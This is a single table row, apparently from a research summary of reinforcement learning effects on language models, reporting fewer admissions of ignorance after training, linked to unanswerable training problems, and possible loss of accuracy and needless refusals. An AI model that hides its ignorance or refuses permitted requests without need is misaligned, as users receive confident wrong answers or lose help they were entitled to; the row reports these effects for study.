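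| Fewer admissions of ignorance after reinforcement learning | Some unanswerable training problems | Possible loss of accuracy and needless refusals |
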